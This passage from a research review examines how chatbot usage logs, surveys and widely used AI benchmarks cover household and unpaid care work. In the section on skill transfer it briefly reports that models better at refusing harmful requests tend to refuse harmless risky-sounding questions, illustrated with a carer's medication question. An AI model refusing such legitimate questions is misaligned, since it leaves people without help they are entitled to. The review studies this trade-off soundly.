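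Resisters may value a task and still not want AI help with it. Suppose a man says that caring for his wife is the most important thing he does, and that he doesn't want a machine involved. An evaluator who takes the first statement as demand for a care assistant has misunderstood him, and a better score on a care benchmark gives him nothing he asked for. This is a real weakness in any argument that infers what developers should build directly from what non-users value.

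Evaluators still have a reason to test for errors in care tasks like his, even where nobody in the household wants help. His daughter may ask a chatbot about her mother's medicines, and the insurer may use a model to process the claim. He and his wife would then bear the consequences of the model's mistakes, though neither of them used it. This supports tests of safety and accuracy more than tests of how much of the caring a model can take over.

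### What people ask for

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 US adults what AI might do. They recruited participants through Prolific, with equal targets for five ethnic groups and two age bands. Participants read about "Tech-X", an imaginary system similar to the chatbots of the time, and a more capable version from five to ten years in the future. They listed tasks that each version could assist with or automate, about seven per person in total.

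For the present-day version, 46% of the tasks concerned personal life and 5% concerned work. One participant wanted meal ideas to suit her family's diets, which would "take much weight off my mental plate". This is another example of the mental load, and she raised it without being asked about housework. But the personal category was broad and also included tasks like turning important emails into a list. Neither description of the AI mentioned a body, so participants had little reason to bring up lifting or laundry.

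The lists also may not show what participants wanted, because the question asked what the technology *could* do. When Mun and colleagues asked about approval separately, 86% of participants said a technology like Tech-X should exist, and 83% said developers should go ahead with the one use each had chosen to examine in detail. Objections were most common for uses at work, at 28%, and personal life was not among the three categories with the most objections. Yet when participants considered what good might come of *not* developing their chosen use, 13% mentioned people spending more time with one another or relying on one another more.

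These participants were probably not typical non-users. When Zhou and colleagues checked 500 Prolific participants in September 2025, fewer than 5% had never used a chatbot. That share was presumably higher when Mun and colleagues ran their survey.

*Unveiling the Inherent Needs* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied a group closer to non-users. It used GPT Builder, OpenAI's tool for making custom chatbots, to find out what middle-aged people needed from AI. Zhou and colleagues, who cite the study as a precedent, report that it had 12 participants and that people with limited experience of ChatGPT wanted help with unpaid labour and with complicated financial and health information. This agrees with the Zhou interviews, but two small studies of volunteers can't establish how many people want this help.

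Evidence from outside the United States is older and more general. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, draws mostly on polls from before ChatGPT's release. In a British study from 2018, 45% of respondents said they would use AI to save time and 29% to reduce errors. People in India and Nigeria tended to associate AI with progress in health care and education. The review's closest findings to housework are favourable attitudes to assistive technology and to systems that predict when something in the home will need maintenance. None of these findings distinguish users from non-users.

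Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have studied unpaid caregivers more directly. In April 2024 the MIT Media Lab and the MIT AgeLab, which studies ageing, held two workshops on generative AI with older adults and caregivers. The AgeLab later adapted the workshop method for a study of family caregiving. Felts's *Using co-design to learn about family caregivers* describes how six groups of family caregivers and older adults each invented an AI tool to solve a caregiving problem.

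Two groups designed tools that would prompt the person being cared for to do things such as take a pill, go for a walk or phone a friend. Making sure a parent does these things is tiring and strains the relationship, and participants thought a chatbot might be more patient than they were. A third group wanted an AI doctor that could give a second opinion at any hour, and a fourth wanted a medical portal that would explain the same records differently to the doctor, the carer and the patient. Even the groups that wanted medical help did not want to remove the human professional.

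These four tools would help with the mental load and with information, but not with physical care such as washing or lifting. They fit AARP's finding that far more people over 50 are interested in AI that monitors safety than in AI for emotional support. Participants also cared about how the tools would treat them. One complained that existing voice assistants for older people "seem to think that getting older equates to being five years old". A benchmark that checked only whether a reminder was correct and on time would miss this problem.

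The method's main weakness, which Felts acknowledges, is that every group in the workshop had to produce a solution that used AI. Carers who would rather have a paid aide, help from a sibling or no "solution" at all had little chance to say so. Surveys can avoid this problem by first asking how much help people want from any source, then whether they would accept it from AI. The Zhou survey included both questions, but Zhou and colleagues haven't published the answers to either. Respondents who wanted a lot more help with caring but were unlikely to use even a good AI tool for it would be the ones who want help from a person.

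## What do current users already ask about home and care?

Chatbot users often ask about their homes, but much less often about caring for others. In April 2026, household activities made up 11% of conversations with Google's main consumer AI products. In the United States, these activities came up about as often as expected from the time people spend on them, while care came up less often than expected. These figures come from usage logs, so they show what users type but not what matters to them, and they can't be used to test the survey gap between users and non-users.

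### How Google sorts a conversation

ATLAS, the study by Iscenko and colleagues at Google, used 14.65 million interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026. They came from the Gemini app, AI Mode (the chatbot in Google Search) and a service that software developers use to send requests to Gemini. The home analysis excludes the developers' requests, nearly all of which concern work, and uses about 10 million conversations.

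Suppose the daughter asks Gemini how to help her father, who has a mended hip, out of the bath. Software first strips out personal information, such as names, contact details and health information. A Gemini model then classifies her question as work or non-work, since a paid aide could ask the same thing as part of a job. Studying and job-hunting count as non-work. Next, a model writes a short summary, and the system discards the original text.

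The system then turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar summaries by repeatedly merging the closest ones into clusters. To protect privacy, it deletes any cluster with fewer than ten users, which also removes unusual problems. About 550,000 clusters remained, with an average of 27 interactions each. The daughter's question might end up in a cluster about helping older relatives to bathe.

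Finally, the model matches each cluster to the categories of the American Time Use Survey (ATUS). It picks one of 17 major categories, then an intermediate category within it, then a detailed one. For the bath question, even the first choice depends on whether the father lives with his daughter. People rarely tell a chatbot who lives with them, so the model often has to choose without that information.

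To test the system, the researchers had Gemini write 2,751 artificial non-work conversations with known categories. The system gave 73% of the resulting clusters the right major category, but only 43% the right intermediate one and 24% the right detailed one. Human raters who looked at real clusters judged 98% of the major labels and 92% of the detailed ones reasonable. However, accepting a plausible label is easier than picking the same one independently, and the raters saw only summaries, so they couldn't notice anything the summaries had lost. The shares for major categories are therefore more trustworthy than those for detailed ones.

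### Conversations compared with hours

Worldwide, leisure accounted for 26.4% of conversations with the app and AI Mode, followed by education at 20.7% and work at 13.5%. Household activities made up 11%, personal care 9%, consumer purchases 5.2%, professional and personal care services 4.8% and travel 2.7%. The other nine major categories, including both categories for looking after other people, together made up less than 7%.

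People also spend very different amounts of time on these activities. To allow for this, Iscenko and colleagues compared US conversations with ATUS diaries, leaving out work and sleep. The over-representation ratio is:

ratio = share of conversations about an activity ÷ share of time spent on it

If government services made up 2% of conversations and 0.1% of people's time, the ratio would be 20. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal.

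| Activity | Over-representation ratio, US |
|---|---|
| Government services and civic obligations | Nearly 20 |
| Professional and personal care services | More than 7 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Consumer purchases | Nearly 3 |
| Household activities | Close to 1 |
| Caring for household members | Below 1 |
| Eating and drinking | About 1/18 |

A topic can have a high ratio even if few conversations are about it. Government services have a ratio of nearly 20, largely because people spend so little time on them. Household activities have a ratio close to 1 but account for more conversations worldwide.

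The ratio for care also gives a rough upper limit on how often the topic comes up. Americans spend an average of about 29 minutes a day caring for household members, which is around 4% of their waking time outside work, assuming they sleep for nine hours. A ratio below 1 therefore means fewer than about one in 25 of their non-work conversations fell into this category. The model often misclassifies one kind of care as the other, but care for people outside the household is under-represented too, so moving conversations between the two categories could not bring both ratios up to 1.

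Within household activities, the ratio varies widely between tasks. Relative to the time each task takes, users ask a lot about repairing appliances and vehicles and little about cleaning, laundry and preparing food. Among tasks that a household could pay someone else to do, the two largest topics were researching purchases and household management, which includes budgets, bills and grocery lists. Even conversations about physical chores are mostly about planning and organising them. Users therefore already use chatbots for some of the mental load that the non-users in the Zhou interviews complained about.

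Iscenko and colleagues also stress that about half of the conversations about medical, legal, financial and government matters happen outside weekday office hours, which sounds useful for a carer who can't phone an insurer from work. Evenings, nights and weekends make up three-quarters of the week, though, so people still ask about these matters disproportionately during office hours. We also can't tell from the logs what people would have done without the chatbot. Search Engine Journal's *Google Data Compares Gemini & AI Mode Use Against Daily Life* points out that someone with a licensing question late at night might have run an ordinary search or waited until morning.

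### Why a low ratio is hard to interpret

Asking about a task is different from doing it. Someone may ask one question about a stew and then cook for two hours, or fold laundry for years without asking any. An hour of laundry and an hour of tax forms need not produce the same number of conversations, so a ratio of 1 is not a natural target. Yang and colleagues make a related point about sleeping and eating, which take many hours but which an assistant can only advise on. Iscenko and colleagues present the comparison as a way to account for how much attention people give each activity, not as a measure of how much work AI takes over.

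Bick and colleagues give a formula that helps to separate the causes. They wrote it for paid work, but it applies equally well at home:

number of chats = how common the task is × share of people who use AI for it × chats per use

Dividing by time roughly removes the first factor but leaves the other two combined. Suppose 100 people spend equal time on laundry and taxes. Thirty of them have one chat each about laundry, and ten have 12 each about taxes. Taxes then have four times as many chats and four times the ratio of chats to time, although three times as many people used AI for laundry.

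The ratio also compares different groups of people, since the conversations come from users of Google's AI and the hours come from Americans in general. If many users are students, education will have a high ratio even if each student asks about it in proportion to the time they spend studying. If users spend half as much time on care as the average American, the ratio for care will be 0.5 even if they ask about it in proportion to their own hours. To correct for this, Google would need to know how its users spend their days.

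Even with that correction, a low ratio for care could have several causes. Parents who have bathed a child hundreds of times may not need advice. A chatbot may be a poor fit because it can't hold the child. Or parents may want advice but have no hand free to type. The willingness-to-pay survey by Yang and colleagues is some evidence against the first explanation, since respondents put a high value on digital help with caring. But they were imagining a perfect assistant, and may find today's chatbots of little use with a toddler. Developers could test whether typing is the obstacle by comparing typed and spoken conversations. If it is, care should make up a larger share of the spoken ones.

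### Care filed under other headings

Logs may also undercount care because a conversation often doesn't reveal its purpose. Bick and colleagues found this problem when they compared chat logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft with their own survey of US workers. In the OpenAI data, "Edit written materials or documents" accounted for 15.1% of work chats, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. Most people who edit do so as part of another task, such as preparing a legal document. The chat includes the editing but not the person's occupation, so the software classifies it under the generic activity.

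As a result, the ten largest of 332 activities accounted for 46% to 61% of use in the chat logs, compared with 22% in the survey. The logs also correlated only weakly with one another (0.08 to 0.38). The survey matched the OpenAI and Anthropic logs more closely when the researchers merged the 332 activities into 37 broader ones, which is another reason to prefer broad categories. The survey is also limited because it relies on workers' memories and covers at most ten tasks per person. Bick and colleagues did not test Google's logs because the task-level data are not public.

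Care seems especially vulnerable to the same error. If the daughter asks whether two medicines are safe together without mentioning her father, she seems to be asking about her own health. "Health-related self care" is among the detailed categories that come up most often in ATLAS relative to the time people spend on them, and some of those questions are probably about other people. Her letter asking for leave could be mistaken for a work task. Redaction strips out health information, which may remove further clues.

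ATUS spreads care across several categories, which adds to the undercount. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 42% of people who gave eldercare did some of it as household activities, such as cooking or cleaning, on the days they provided it, while only 21% did some under caring for household members. A question about soft meals for a frail parent could therefore be correctly counted as food preparation. How much care is hidden this way is unknown, but the published ratio is better evidence about what falls under the care label than about all the caring that users do.

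### What ChatGPT and Copilot users asked

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT covered 1.5 million conversations from May 2024 to July 2025. Tech Digest reports that practical guidance, writing and seeking information together made up 77% of use. Because these categories group requests by type, a recipe, a homework problem and advice on lifting a patient could all count as practical guidance. The headline results therefore provide little information about home and care.

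Most use is personal. Non-work use of ChatGPT had reached 73% by June 2025, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT is now used more for personal tasks than work study finds* (2025), and Iscenko and colleagues cite a later OpenAI figure of about 69%. Google's 86% is higher partly because AI Mode belongs to a search engine, which people use for everyday questions. The difference may also arise because OpenAI counts messages, while ATLAS counts whole conversations. Work conversations tend to be longer, so counting messages gives work a larger share.

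Microsoft's data allow a more direct comparison. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) studies 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The sample includes up to 250 users from each country and excludes anyone with fewer than five conversations. One of the paper's five categories, household production, covers cooking, cleaning, childcare, repairs, personal finance and similar tasks. Personal care, which means looking after oneself, is separate.

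Their software first summarised everything they had sampled from a user, then used that summary to help sort each conversation. The summary supplied some of the context that Bick and colleagues found missing elsewhere. If the daughter had mentioned her father's hip on Monday, the software could take that into account when sorting her question about painkillers on Tuesday. Daepp and Slaughter found the extra context made the sorting substantially better, though two human reviewers still agreed with each other only 70% of the time.

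In the Microsoft study, household production and personal care together were the main use for fewer than 10% of users across countries. This is compatible with Google's 11%, because Google counted conversations, while Microsoft classified users by their main use. Someone who asks nine questions about school and one about dinner adds a household conversation to Google's total, but counts only as a schooling user in Microsoft's study. In two-thirds of the countries, most early users mainly used AI for schooling. The Microsoft data are also two years older, and students may have been among the first to try chatbots.

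Both studies found more household use in richer countries. Daepp and Slaughter report a correlation of 0.76 between national income and household production as a main use. Chatbot users in poorer countries may be more likely to be students, so the correlation doesn't necessarily mean that people there do less housework or care less about it. The American ratios have the same problem of unrepresentative users.

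### Households that browse with ChatGPT

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied browsing records from over 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024, collected by software the households had agreed to install on their home computers. The researchers could see that someone had opened ChatGPT, but inferred the purpose from the sites visited within 30 minutes. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that popular ones included Grammarly, LinkedIn and the study site Quizlet. Blank and colleagues conclude that households use ChatGPT mainly for productive tasks such as education, job searches and research.

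The researchers estimate that ChatGPT makes such online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient, so a task that used to take an hour would take 22 to 34 minutes. They inferred this gain in several steps, without timing any tasks.

They first scored each household by the share of its 2021 browsing, before ChatGPT existed, that was on sites whose functions a chatbot could take over. Households one standard deviation higher on this score were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024. They then compared how browsing changed in demographically similar households with different scores, and attributed the difference to ChatGPT. By this method, adopting ChatGPT raised leisure browsing by about 150 log points, to roughly four and a half times its earlier level, while time on productive tasks stayed the same.

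The researchers used a mathematical model of how households divide their time to estimate the efficiency gain implied by this shift. The model requires an estimate of how people split extra browsing time between leisure and productive tasks, which the researchers based on rainy days, when people browse more. They then calculated how much more efficient productive tasks must have become for households to choose so much extra leisure.

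The estimate's weak point is the small difference in adoption. An effect of 150 log points per adopter means only about 4% more leisure browsing for a household one standard deviation higher on the score (0.025 × 150 = 3.75 log points). If such households would have increased their leisure browsing by a few per cent anyway, perhaps because their tastes were changing, the method would count that increase as an effect of ChatGPT and multiply it by 40. Blank and colleagues adjust for income, age, region and the general mix of sites, but they can't rule this out completely.

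Even if the estimate is right, it covers little household or care work. The records leave out everything people do offline or on phones, which a parent in a kitchen would probably use to ask a question. Iscenko and colleagues convert the estimate into time savings of 43% to 64%, but assume savings of only 0.5% to 5% when they value AI's help with cooking, childcare and other household work. On 17.8 hours of such work a week, the lower range would save 5 to 53 minutes. These savings are also assumptions, so neither study measured how much time AI saves in housework.

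### Neglected, or ranked lower?

Users rank household tasks lower but clearly don't neglect them. Figures implied by the Zhou survey put physical labour among the three most important tasks for only about one adopter in ten, yet one Google conversation in nine concerns household activities. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because many of those conversations are about budgeting or repairs, which the survey's examples of cleaning, cooking and yard work don't mention. Still, people evidently ask chatbots for help with chores they wouldn't call a priority.

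Care shows the opposite pattern. About a quarter of the adopters in the Zhou survey put caring for others in their top three, but it accounts for only a small share of conversations. Some of the gap exists because the survey option included emotional support and pets, and some probably exists because care questions were filed under health or cooking. If the rest of the gap is real, a developer who set task weights from these conversations would underweight care even by existing users' priorities.

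## How much household and care work do widely used benchmarks contain?

Widely used benchmarks appear to contain little household work apart from online shopping, and hardly any care work. None of the 40 results that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra comes from a test devoted to either. The exact amount is unknown, because the largest audit of benchmark content sorted tasks by paid occupation and had no category for unpaid work. Developers might argue that a model with strong general skills will also do well at work in the home, and recent research gives this some support, mainly for tasks with short answers that a program can check.

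### A literature review without counts

Zhou and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, for research that could meet the needs their interviewees had described. They grouped the tasks they found into themes. They concluded that some tasks were missing, and that researchers studied others in a form that did not suit non-adopters.

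The researchers judged that the missing tasks were mainly physical and domestic. They cite seven papers as exceptions, including work on recipe datasets, but argue that such research often prioritizes technical novelty over the needs of any particular group of people. Scheduling has the same problem. One interviewee wanted help with timetables, but the work the researchers found on language models as schedulers was about running computer systems efficiently.

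For two tasks, looking up information and using technology, existing research did not match what the interviewees needed. Question-answering datasets mostly contain factual questions based on a passage, an exam or a search query, whereas the interviewees wanted to understand their own insurance, pension or immigration case. Research on models that operate websites has concentrated on shopping, dining and travel, but one interviewee had spent almost two years trying to find a dentist through online booking systems. Researchers had also used chatbots to help clinicians get an insurer's advance approval for a procedure, while a patient would need the same technology to explain what the policy covers.

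This review shows what a mismatch looks like, but it is weak evidence that household and care tasks are absent. Zhou and colleagues don't count the papers they read or the papers in each theme, so "rare" could mean one in 50 or one in 5,000. They also chose the archive to study language models at an early stage, before other fields adapt them, so they would have missed, for example, a collection of questions from dementia carers in a nursing journal.

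Researchers publish many datasets that no developer ever runs on a new model, so even a complete review of the archive would not show specifically what widely used benchmarks contain. To find that out, someone has to open those benchmarks and sort their tasks.

### Sorting 72,342 tasks by occupation

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, did this for 43 benchmarks with a total of 72,342 tasks. All 43 test agents, so the audit leaves out ordinary question-and-answer tests.

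The researchers built two lists of categories from O*NET. One has 23 job families, such as legal work or food preparation, which divide into occupations and then into specific tasks. The other has 41 skills, such as getting information or working with computers. They gave each benchmark task to GPT-5 along with the lists, and asked it to name every category that applied. They then calculated coverage:

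coverage = categories with at least one benchmark task ÷ all categories in the list

Together the benchmarks covered 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 skills (85.4%). Coverage was higher for skills partly because they are so general. For example, a task about booking a meeting room belongs to one or two kinds of job, but it could involve getting information, coordinating people and using a computer.

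A benchmark covers a task family if it has even one task in it, so coverage doesn't measure how many tasks each family has. A benchmark with 999 coding tasks and one about looking after a toddler covers two of the 23 families, or 8.7%, the same as a benchmark with 500 of each.

The distribution of tasks is therefore more informative than the coverage figure. Wang and colleagues found that benchmark examples were overwhelmingly concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which employs 7.6% of American workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7% and legal work for 0.3%. Far too many tasks tested the skills of getting information and working with computers, and very few tested interacting with other people. This matters for care because much of it consists of persuading, reassuring and coordinating people.

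The job family closest to care work is personal care and service, which Wang and colleagues describe as "underexplored". It is an imperfect stand-in because it includes hairdressers and tour guides as well as childcare workers, and leaves out home health aides, who are classed under healthcare support.

### How reliable the sorting is

GPT-5 assigned 91.2% of the tasks to a valid domain and 95.5% to a valid skill. Wang and colleagues report in the main text that people checked 90 of these assignments and agreed with 90.9% of the domains and 89.3% of the skills. In the appendix, they report that three graduate students checked 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with 92% of the domains and 93% of the skills. The two accounts give different sample sizes and numbers of checkers, but similar rates. These rates are probably slightly too high, because the students judged whether GPT-5's label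 was suitable instead of choosing their own.

An error rate of about 10% can't account for the concentration in computing, but it could greatly distort the results for a small category. If only 0.3% of tasks truly belong to a category, a few mistaken labels could double its measured share or reduce it to zero.

Sampling adds to this problem. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 label only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks, because they sampled each large benchmark and stopped once extra tasks added few new categories. They reshuffled the sampled tasks 500 times and found that the stopping rule gave stable results, but reshuffling can't reveal what the sample left out. If one task in 1,000 in a large benchmark were about care, a random sample of 300 would contain no care tasks about 74% of the time.

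### Why unpaid work has no row

The audit has a more basic limit for household and care work, because O*NET has no category for family roles such as parent or daughter. The audit would assign tasks about caring for one's own family to paid occupations or to nothing, and it wouldn't reveal whether a benchmark lacked such tasks. Wang and colleagues also included a benchmark only if some of its tasks matched real jobs, which could exclude one entirely about family life.

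Such a system can count household tasks as paid work, as two of the 43 benchmarks illustrate. BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation in which robots do everyday activities such as chores, supplied 50 tasks, which GPT-5 matched to nine of the 23 job families. WebShop, in which a model has to find and buy a product that fits a description, has 12,251 tasks, or 17% of the total. Shopping is household work, but the audit counts WebShop towards two job families.

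Sorting the same tasks by time-use category would therefore give a different result. Household work might make up a sizeable share of the pool, though nearly all of it would be choosing products in an online shop. Care would probably still be close to zero. This audit would be fairly easy to run, since Wang and colleagues have published their method and Iscenko and colleagues have already sorted chatbot conversations by time-use category. It would also distinguish benchmarks with no household tasks from benchmarks with thousands of copies of one, two problems that the O*NET version merges.

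### Everyday requests that no benchmark tests

Benchmarks also miss much of what current users do. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) compares common uses of language models with the benchmarks in seven developers' release notes. Miller and Tang started with job tasks from a survey of more than 18,000 Danish workers and grouped the tasks that ChatGPT could speed up into six capabilities. They then checked these capabilities against more than four million requests to Claude by hand-sorting the 100 most frequent job tasks, which made up just over half of all use.

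| Capability | Share of the use examined | Test Miller and Tang judged best |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None |
| Generating text or ideas | 25.5% | Chatbot Arena, creative writing |
| Retrieving information | 16.6% | SimpleQA |
| Summarizing | 16.6% | MRCR |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | None |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several capabilities. Reviewing work, such as telling someone whether a letter to their insurer sounds too angry, was the second most common capability, but Miller and Tang found no widely used benchmark for it as of mid-2025.

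This finding weakens one part of Zhou and colleagues' argument, the claim that benchmarks suit people who already use chatbots. A capability involved in more than half of the use in this sample had no test. Benchmarks seem to suit some users, especially programmers, and to neglect many others along with non-users.

Miller and Tang can't say how much of the neglected use happens at home, because both of their sources describe job tasks. In the data on Claude, every request had already been matched to O*NET, a database of occupations. Like the audit by Wang and colleagues, their comparison has no household category, so it can't show whether benchmarks lack household tasks.

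### Two launch posts in autumn 2026

When developers release a model, they publish a table of benchmark results to compare it with rival models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has 40 rows of results in nine groups.

| Group | Rows | What the tests involve |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 3 | Operating desktop software |
| Professional work | 7 | Business workflows, design, data science, web research |
| Coding | 6 | Fixing and extending software, moving databases |
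| Academic | 4 | Research mathematics, difficult science questions |
| Science and health | 4 | Genetics, medicinal chemistry, help for health professionals |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | Turning software flaws into working attacks |
| Alignment | 6 | Staying within authorised limits, not making things up |
| Long context | 2 | Finding passages in very long texts |
| Abstract reasoning | 3 | Puzzles with unfamiliar rules |

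None of the 40 rows is devoted to household work or unpaid care. The nearest is HealthBench Professional, which, as its name suggests, concerns the work of clinicians. The three computer-use tests and the web research test may include some errands of the kind people do for their families, so the benchmarks could still contain some individual household or care tasks.

OpenAI advertises the model for household paperwork, such as filling out online forms and organising a calendar, and promises help with "many time-consuming life tasks". The post illustrates these tasks with recorded demonstrations, while the table includes six measures of coding. Yet household activities and care made up almost half of the total value in the survey by Yang and colleagues, who also work at OpenAI.

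The table for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is similar. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, counts 14 benchmarks, and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counts 15 lines of scores, because one benchmark has two lines. Together they describe eight of the benchmarks. Two test coding, and the others test cybersecurity, protein design, business workflows, knowledge work, freelance jobs and simulated robotics.

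None of the eight is clearly about home or care, although simulated robots might be doing chores. The remaining six could include a household test, but that seems unlikely because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the models as built for "the most daunting technical challenges" and discusses results under coding, cybersecurity, and science and engineering.

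Developers use launch tables to advertise their models, and they run many tests that they don't publish. OpenAI or Anthropic may well check privately how a model answers a tired parent. The tables show which results developers compete over in public. At present, a rival that improved its score on a care benchmark would not improve its standing in either table.

### Why these tasks are scarce

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience", meaning that researchers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and have answers a program can verify. Even work done on a computer can be poorly covered. They estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but both have very few benchmark tasks. Care tasks are also hard to describe and hard for a program to verify.

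Ease of marking can't be the whole explanation, though. Data structuring, such as converting a list of references from one style to another, has no benchmark, even though Miller and Tang say it can have an objectively correct result. Creative writing is much harder to mark but has at least two benchmarks. Developers and researchers also have to find a task interesting enough to test, and few seem to have been interested in reformatting references or comparing home-care agencies.

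A second possible cause is that evaluators learn from usage logs what people want. Zhou and colleagues point out that logs overrepresent frequent users. Miller and Tang suggest this could favour programmers, who may send dozens of messages while fixing one fault, whereas a teacher sends a single request to polish an email. Nearly two-thirds of the heavily used requests in the Claude data involved technical assistance, although a survey Miller and Tang cite found that 88% of employees who use AI at work are not in technical jobs. If evaluators write tests to match the logs, coding will dominate the tests.

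But usage logs can't explain a complete absence of household tests. Household activities make up 11% of Google's consumer conversations, so a table of 40 results in the same proportions would have about four rows on tasks such as cooking, repairs and budgets. The GPT-6 Astra table has none. Logs better explain the lack of care tests, because care makes up a much smaller share of the conversations and would get one or two rows at most. If developers followed consumer logs more closely, they would test household tasks more than they do now.

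The people who write and rate answers are a third possible cause. Researchers often hire them through websites such as Prolific, where Zhou and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of 500 participants had never used a chatbot. They used the site's standard sampling and didn't filter for chatbot use. They compare this result with a Pew finding from June 2025 that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. Someone who had used only Gemini would count as a user in the Prolific survey but not in Pew's, but that difference can't account for a gap of more than 60 points.

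Zhou and colleagues suggest giving non-adopters' ratings more weight. This would be hard with an ordinary Prolific sample. Suppose 20 of 500 raters have never used a chatbot. To make up half of the result, each would need 24 times the weight of any other rater. Their views would still come from only 20 people, so the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points on an evenly split question. Recruiting more non-users would work much better than weighting the few in the sample.

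The Prolific experiment also shows only who the raters are, not whether people who avoid chatbots would rate an answer about a frail parent differently or propose different tasks. The shortage of non-users on Prolific probably affects training data, which relies heavily on hired raters, more than it affects the tests in launch tables, because specialists write many of those tests. The shortage also does little to explain why a developer publishes five cybersecurity results.

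A commercial motive probably matters too. Franzen suggests that the most useful figure for corporate engineering teams is $6.72, the average cost per task on a coding benchmark with Claude Fable 5.2 at one of its settings. Companies that pay by the amount of text a model processes want to know such costs before they buy. A family on a monthly subscription is a smaller customer and is unlikely to compare benchmark tables.

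### Would general skills transfer?

Developers could argue that they don't need household benchmarks because a model that reasons well about physics and contracts should also manage a medication schedule. Tests of physics and contract reasoning would then predict performance on household tasks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) offers the best recent evidence on whether performance carries over between tasks like this, though it doesn't cover household tasks.

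The researchers ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen were presented as measuring a capability (knowledge, reasoning, comprehension or summarization), and 39 concerned safety. The researchers dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. For each pair of remaining benchmarks, they compared the two rankings of the models, using a correlation that is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

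Model rankings on benchmarks for different capabilities mostly agreed about as closely as rankings on benchmarks for the same capability, with summarization as the exception. If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities, rankings on two reasoning benchmarks should agree more closely than rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark.

Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in individual answers. They hid a fifth of the models' answers and tried to predict which were correct, first with one ability score per model for both benchmarks, then with a separate score for each benchmark. Their measure of accuracy runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. Separate scores raised accuracy by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Models that do better on reasoning therefore seem to do better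 on knowledge too.

If household questions follow the same pattern, existing benchmarks already show roughly which model is best at answering them. This is plausible for questions such as how long cooked rice keeps or what a clause in a policy means, because they resemble the questions in those benchmarks. There are several reasons to doubt that it holds for the rest of household and care work.

Rankings don't show whether any model is good enough. Three models could score 90%, 85% and 80% on science questions and 45%, 40% and 35% on questions about caring for someone after a hip operation. The two rankings would agree perfectly, yet all three models would give bad care advice more than half the time. A carer needs to know the scores on the care questions, which a correlation between the rankings doesn't provide.

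The agreement may also arise because the study compared very unequal models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Larger models tend to be better at almost everything, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of this general ability. Among leading models, the order changes from test to test. In OpenAI's table, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions (65.0% to 57.2%), but lower on business workflows (31.4% to 41.4%). The exam scores would therefore be little help to someone choosing between the two for household paperwork.

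Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models similarly, and that sharing a format predicted similar rankings better than sharing a subject did. Benchmarks in which a language model judges free-form answers formed a separate group. A test about care would probably need such a judge, so its rankings may not match those of multiple-choice exams. The study excluded multi-turn conversations and anything that required human graders, which rules out most of what a worried relative would want from a chatbot.

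Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that sounded risky. Many questions about care allow either mistake. If the daughter asks whether she can crush her father's painkiller into his food, a refusal leaves her to guess, but a careless yes could lead her to crush a slow-release pill and give him the whole dose at once. A model's general ability doesn't determine how it handles such questions, and the safety benchmarks often ranked models differently on how well they refused.

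Wang and colleagues add some evidence that agents' skills are uneven. In the records they analysed, agents did best on self-contained work such as analysis and design, but struggled to find information and to coordinate with other people, even in fairly simple tasks. Coordination is a large part of the mental load, so strong coding results may be a poor guide to how well an agent arranges a week of visits among three siblings.

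It is therefore reasonable to guess that performance transfers to household facts and paperwork, but much less so for conversations about care. The guess is easy to check because Desai and colleagues have released their data. Anyone with a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and see which existing tests its results agree with. Researchers could do this with several household benchmarks published since late 2025.

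## How well do models do on newer tests of household and care tasks?

Leading models now do fairly well on household and care tasks that need only a computer, though scores depend on how each test defines success. On LifeVal, which OpenAI published in November 2026, the best models earn just over 80% of the available points. On EverydayBench, where work must be nearly complete to pass, the best models pass 55% of the tasks. On DailySafe, which tests for dangerous advice, the best models handle about 93% of cases safely, but one small model handles only 3% safely.

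LifeVal comes closest to what Zhou and colleagues asked for, because its makers chose tasks by asking members of the public what help they would pay for, whether or not they already ask a chatbot for it. OpenAI had been using LifeVal for a year to track its models and decide what to improve, according to *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a post by 박정환 (2026) on a Korean forum for software developers.

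### From dollars to task counts

Yang and colleagues began with the activities in the American Time Use Survey and the Multinational Time Use Study, a database of time diaries from 25 countries. They dropped paid work, which another OpenAI benchmark covers, and merged closely related activities, such as medical care for adults and for children. Combining these makes some sense for a chatbot, since the paperwork is similar, but it hides how much people would pay for help with a sick parent compared with a sick child.

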